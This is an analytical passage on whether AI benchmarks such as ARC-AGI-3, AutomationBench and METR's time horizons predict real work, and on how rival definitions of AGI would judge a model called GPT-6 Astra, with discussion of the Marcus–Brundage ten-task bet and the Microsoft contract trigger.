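ARC-AGI-3 may predict useful work better. Its standard scores rank Astra first, Opus 5 second and Sol third, the same order as on AutomationBench in OpenAI's table. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra and Sol the same score, 61, on an index that combines several tests, so the index didn't reflect Astra's improvement at office work. But two rankings of three models have a one-in-six chance of matching by luck, and Foster's higher ARC-AGI-3 score for Sol would put it ahead of Opus 5.

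### Work without an answer key

Both kinds of test are weakest on work with no answer to check against. METR included some work like this in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

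Mathematics and AutomationBench scores would not reveal this weakness, because both tests have fixed criteria for success. Yet the same update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A forecast based on coding tasks could therefore be accurate for coding but much too optimistic about AI's ability to choose a research direction.

### From work tests to real jobs

Work tests leave out much of what happens on the job. In SWE-bench, a popular software benchmark, models fix problems in real programs and automatic checks grade the results. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such programs rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. A model that passed 80% of the checks might therefore produce acceptable work only 40% of the time. Some newer tests are designed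 to close this gap. One version of FrontierCode, a coding test, grades a change by whether a maintainer would accept it.

METR likewise warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of a professional's work. Its tasks are self-contained, so they suit a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee has context that a newcomer lacks, such as why the last fix failed or what a client dislikes. The agents METR tested also did worse on messier tasks, and worse when testers judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

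Success in one line of work may not carry over to another. Gemini 4 Argon came second on AutomationBench's sales tasks, with 58%. But it came only sixth on Google's own test of building Android apps, according to the Japanese technology site HelenTech (2026), and passed about half as many tasks as the leader. Scores may also not match users' experience. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance* (Schoon, 2026) describes a report that Gemini 4 struggled in real use despite its high scores. Google disputed the report.

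Practice can also distort scores on workplace benchmarks. Zapier publishes 600 AutomationBench tasks and describes how developers can use the benchmark's partial scores as rewards in training. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. Unlike practice on coloured grids, such training may make a model more useful at work, but it can also raise a benchmark score faster than it improves performance in offices that don't resemble the benchmark.

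Data from actual use avoid many of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how coding agents were changing the company's research. Agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The results depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

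*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with time horizons. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

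The exact ratios are doubtful. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from an index of other test scores, and 26.7 hours is well beyond what METR says it can measure. Employees may also delegate impossible tasks, which a benchmark's designers would remove. But even if the benchmark horizons were divided by ten, the matched models' horizons would still be three or four times the companies' own figures. This is good evidence that a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates how much work a company can hand over to a model.

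Data from actual use can mislead as well. As agents improve, employees give them harder tasks, so the success rate can stay the same while the agents become much more useful. Measures of activity can also overstate progress. In September, OpenAI said its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures because research has other bottlenecks.

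The most relevant evidence is often confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that the pace of progress may have doubled. The report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so outsiders can't check whether any published test score would have predicted the result.

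## What the rival definitions say about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with scores on dozens of tests. Within a week, some people had decided that Astra was an AGI, others that it wasn't, and others that the question made little sense. They had all seen the same scores, and few disputed them, but they defined AGI differently and so cared about different tests.

### What Brockman and Huang said

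At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI, then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "blurry" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

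Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), the same post credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and said 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest in the claim is a good reason to ask for his evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

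Neither man named a test. In The Next Web's reading, Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. That description is no easier to test than the charter's definition, which is about valuable work.

Six months earlier, in March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked Huang how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang accepted this as a test of AGI and answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," adding that the company would not have to keep its value, according to Fortune (2026). If he was right, AGI existed before Astra.

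He did not mention the test in September. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who says such a company remains hypothetical until an AI agent, or one person with an AI model, has built one. In a much smaller trial, an AI-run shop in San Francisco fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave without proper thought and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Nearly all of those months came before Astra's release, so the loss is weak evidence of what Astra can do.

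### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society replied to both men by comparing the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the past 75 years. It began by pointing out that none of these tests is generally accepted, and it did not choose a threshold of its own.

Direct evidence was available for some of the proposed tests. ARC Prize had run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had published Astra's scores in mathematics, computer use, programming and simulated office work. These results are only partial evidence of whether Astra meets the definitions based on learning and on work.

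For two other tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 had passed a version of the Turing test, and Astra would probably pass too, since OpenAI's models have not become worse at conversation. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Evidence from earlier models is less useful here because the test is unclear. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces any particular sentence, so under a loose interpretation almost anything it writes would pass.

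The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on the remaining dimensions. Its list of proposals includes the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house, and the robot student test, in which a robot must earn a university degree. A third test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, automatically generates new interactive environments and adjusts to systems of different levels and speeds. OpenAI's launch results contain nothing like these three tests, so anyone who defines AGI by one of them had no basis for judging whether Astra met their definition.

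The AGI Society also distinguished Astra's work from that of a more capable internal OpenAI model. The internal model found the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra then translated the proof into a form a computer could check.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", and that no single test will probably ever be enough because AGI is meant to be "general". A set of very different tasks, agreed in advance, would address part of his objection.

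### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on such a set of ten tasks in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by that date. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Both accept that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

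They say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two need an expert, and that four would challenge the most proficient people. The grouping below follows the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot and characters |
| | Do the same for a new novel |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
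| | Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
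| | Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The bet's rules address several problems that make other tests hard to interpret. Ten separate programs can't share the work, but developers may use reasonable resources to adapt a system to a task, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time. A panel of judges decides, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that progress in robot hardware would not settle the bet. A system could therefore win the bet without any of the animal abilities that some researchers think should come first.

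When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see Astra try them. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes these comments. After Huang's post, Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the claim "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. A weak source, the unsigned news digest *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Marcus conceded that Astra had succeeded at one or two of the ten.

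The published evidence on Astra is patchy. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it might do well on the video game task, though commercial games are far richer than ARC's. Its record in formalising Navier–Stokes is promising for the last task, but the judges will require success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, so it is doubtful that it could reliably write long programs without bugs. For legal work, OpenAI cites a customer's praise but does not report how many cases Astra invented.

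On discovery, Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. This is an advance, but it would be hard to call it paradigm-shifting. The later proofs by other models are stronger candidates for that label, if the judges count mathematics as science.

The eight-task rule is stricter than it looks. A system that could do everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would have only six successes. Formalising proofs would make seven, and it would still need to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This seems right, since most people whom everyone considers generally intelligent couldn't do eight of the tasks.

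Forrester also says that Marcus "shifted the debate" to these tasks after helping Hendrycks and colleagues write a different definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. In fact, the bet came ten months before the definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder standard in response to Astra meeting an easier one. But he has endorsed two standards, and a system could easily meet one but not the other.

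Roytburg's article presents the ten tasks as a way of making the definition concrete, but a typical well-educated adult could not write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is one of the tasks. The article then quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who says that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had an AI move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, which took three hours of supervision. That is a fair complaint about how well AI does useful work, but he was using GPT-5.6, not Astra.

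### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the four main definitions to Astra and its successors, along with the view that no threshold is worth looking for.

| Definition of AGI | What testers should evaluate | Test | Evidence in 2026 | Verdict and its weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning any human skill | How efficiently a system learns something new | ARC-AGI-3 | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness; GPT-6.2 scored 100% | Met for short games with hidden rules, not shown for skills that take months. A few dozen games stand in for "any skill". |
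| The full range of mental abilities | Whether it matches a well-educated adult in every domain | Separate tests in ten domains | No Astra profile to set beside GPT-5's 57% from 2025 | Undecided. Human categories of ability may not fit machines. |
| Animal and child abilities first | How well it copes with objects and space without instructions | Hidden-food tasks in a virtual arena | Apparently no run with Astra, though it handles objects well through robots | Undecided. Clumsy controls can look like poor understanding. |
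| Economically valuable work | Whether it outperforms people at most such work | GDPval, AutomationBench | OpenAI gave no GDPval score; Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown. The office tasks were picked for difficulty, and nobody has settled what "most work" means. |
| No threshold at all | How well it does each job, and what changes as a result | Trials of each use, economic data | Good results in some uses and poor ones in others | No verdict. Someone who needs a warning before the effects arrive gets little help. |

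Some definitions outside the table give clearer answers because their requirements are looser or stricter. Musser notes that AGI arrived years ago under some of them, such as Agüera y Arcas's, which requires only generality. Bach requires a far more compact system, a condition that would exclude every large language model.

The definitions can also lead to different judgments of a single ability. OpenAI's coding tool lets Astra keep notes during a long task and search earlier parts of the work for details missing from the notes. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its network or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. By that standard, the notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such workarounds, so a grader who followed them closely might give Astra little or no credit for storing new memories, even if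 it never forgot a customer's request. Further testing would not resolve this, because both sides could agree on exactly what Astra remembers and still grade it differently.

People who reject a threshold still need evidence about effects, and Halperin suggests looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates would rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. Astra's release hardly moved real rates. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases.

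This is useful evidence that investors do not expect growth of 10% a year, but much weaker evidence about what Astra can do. Investors may be wrong, or they may think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a very capable system will take decades to spread through the economy. In that case, a system could meet every definition in the table except the one about work without changing bond prices.

### What depended on the word

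For several years, a declaration of AGI could have had large financial consequences. Microsoft's original licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a low threshold and Microsoft from a high one. Accountants could at least check the reported threshold of $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies agreed instead that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration.

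They have since dropped the trigger, and Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. At the September briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had come close to saying the same shortly before the launch. Under the 2025 agreement, a formal claim of AGI would have gone to a panel that had to settle on a definition and examine the evidence. With that clause gone, OpenAI's president, Brockman, could say that AGI was here without triggering such a review.

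Companies still benefit from choosing definitions that suit them. 吴 observes that OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI fits its recent products, such as reasoning models and agents. OpenAI's publicity for Astra fits that definition less well. The launch announcement opens with near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark; ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games; and ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The much lower scores on office tasks come further down, and GDPval is missing.

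Other organizations' tests match their definitions more closely. Google DeepMind and ARC Prize both base their tests on their own definitions. Huxiu describes Anthropic's goal as AI that speeds up research, and Anthropic has let METR assess how much its models do so. A close match has a scientific advantage because the test measures what the definition describes. But a company that chooses both the definition and the test can choose ones on which it expects to do well. The results most worth looking for are those needed to judge a model by the company's own definition but missing from its announcement.

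### Disagreement near a vague target

The dispute over Astra has led some people to conclude that AGI can't have arrived, and others that the word never meant anything. Huxiu draws the first conclusion, arguing that the dispute would have ended if a system had crossed the threshold. It notes that even three OpenAI executives each gave a different account of the company's progress.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers a better explanation. He argues that people should expect to disagree more about a vague target as they get near it, and that this does not show the target was meaningless. Suppose three people think an AGI must be able to do 60, 80 and 99 of the same hundred tasks, respectively. When the best system can do five, all three say that AGI is a long way off, and they may never notice that they define it differently. When a system can do 85, two say AGI has arrived and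 the third says it hasn't, even though none of them has changed their definition.

On this account, the loud argument of September 2026 is roughly what we would expect if AI had come close to the thresholds set by the rival definitions. The account can't show which of those thresholds Astra has passed. It also does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case against milestones, which rests on the slow spread of technology, not on disagreement. If anything, the two views fit together. 吴 cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to identify the turning point, even in hindsight.

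Irving's argument works best when the definitions differ only in how much they require. The three people in the example would rank any two systems in the same order. A definition based on profits might rank them differently, because profits depend on more than ability.

Serious definitions of AGI can also rank systems differently. In OpenAI's own results, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Astra, 63.1 to 61.2, on Artificial Analysis' index, a broad average of several tests. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high as Opus. Someone who defines AGI as breadth and someone who defines it as fast learning could therefore disagree about which model was closer to it, whatever threshold they set.
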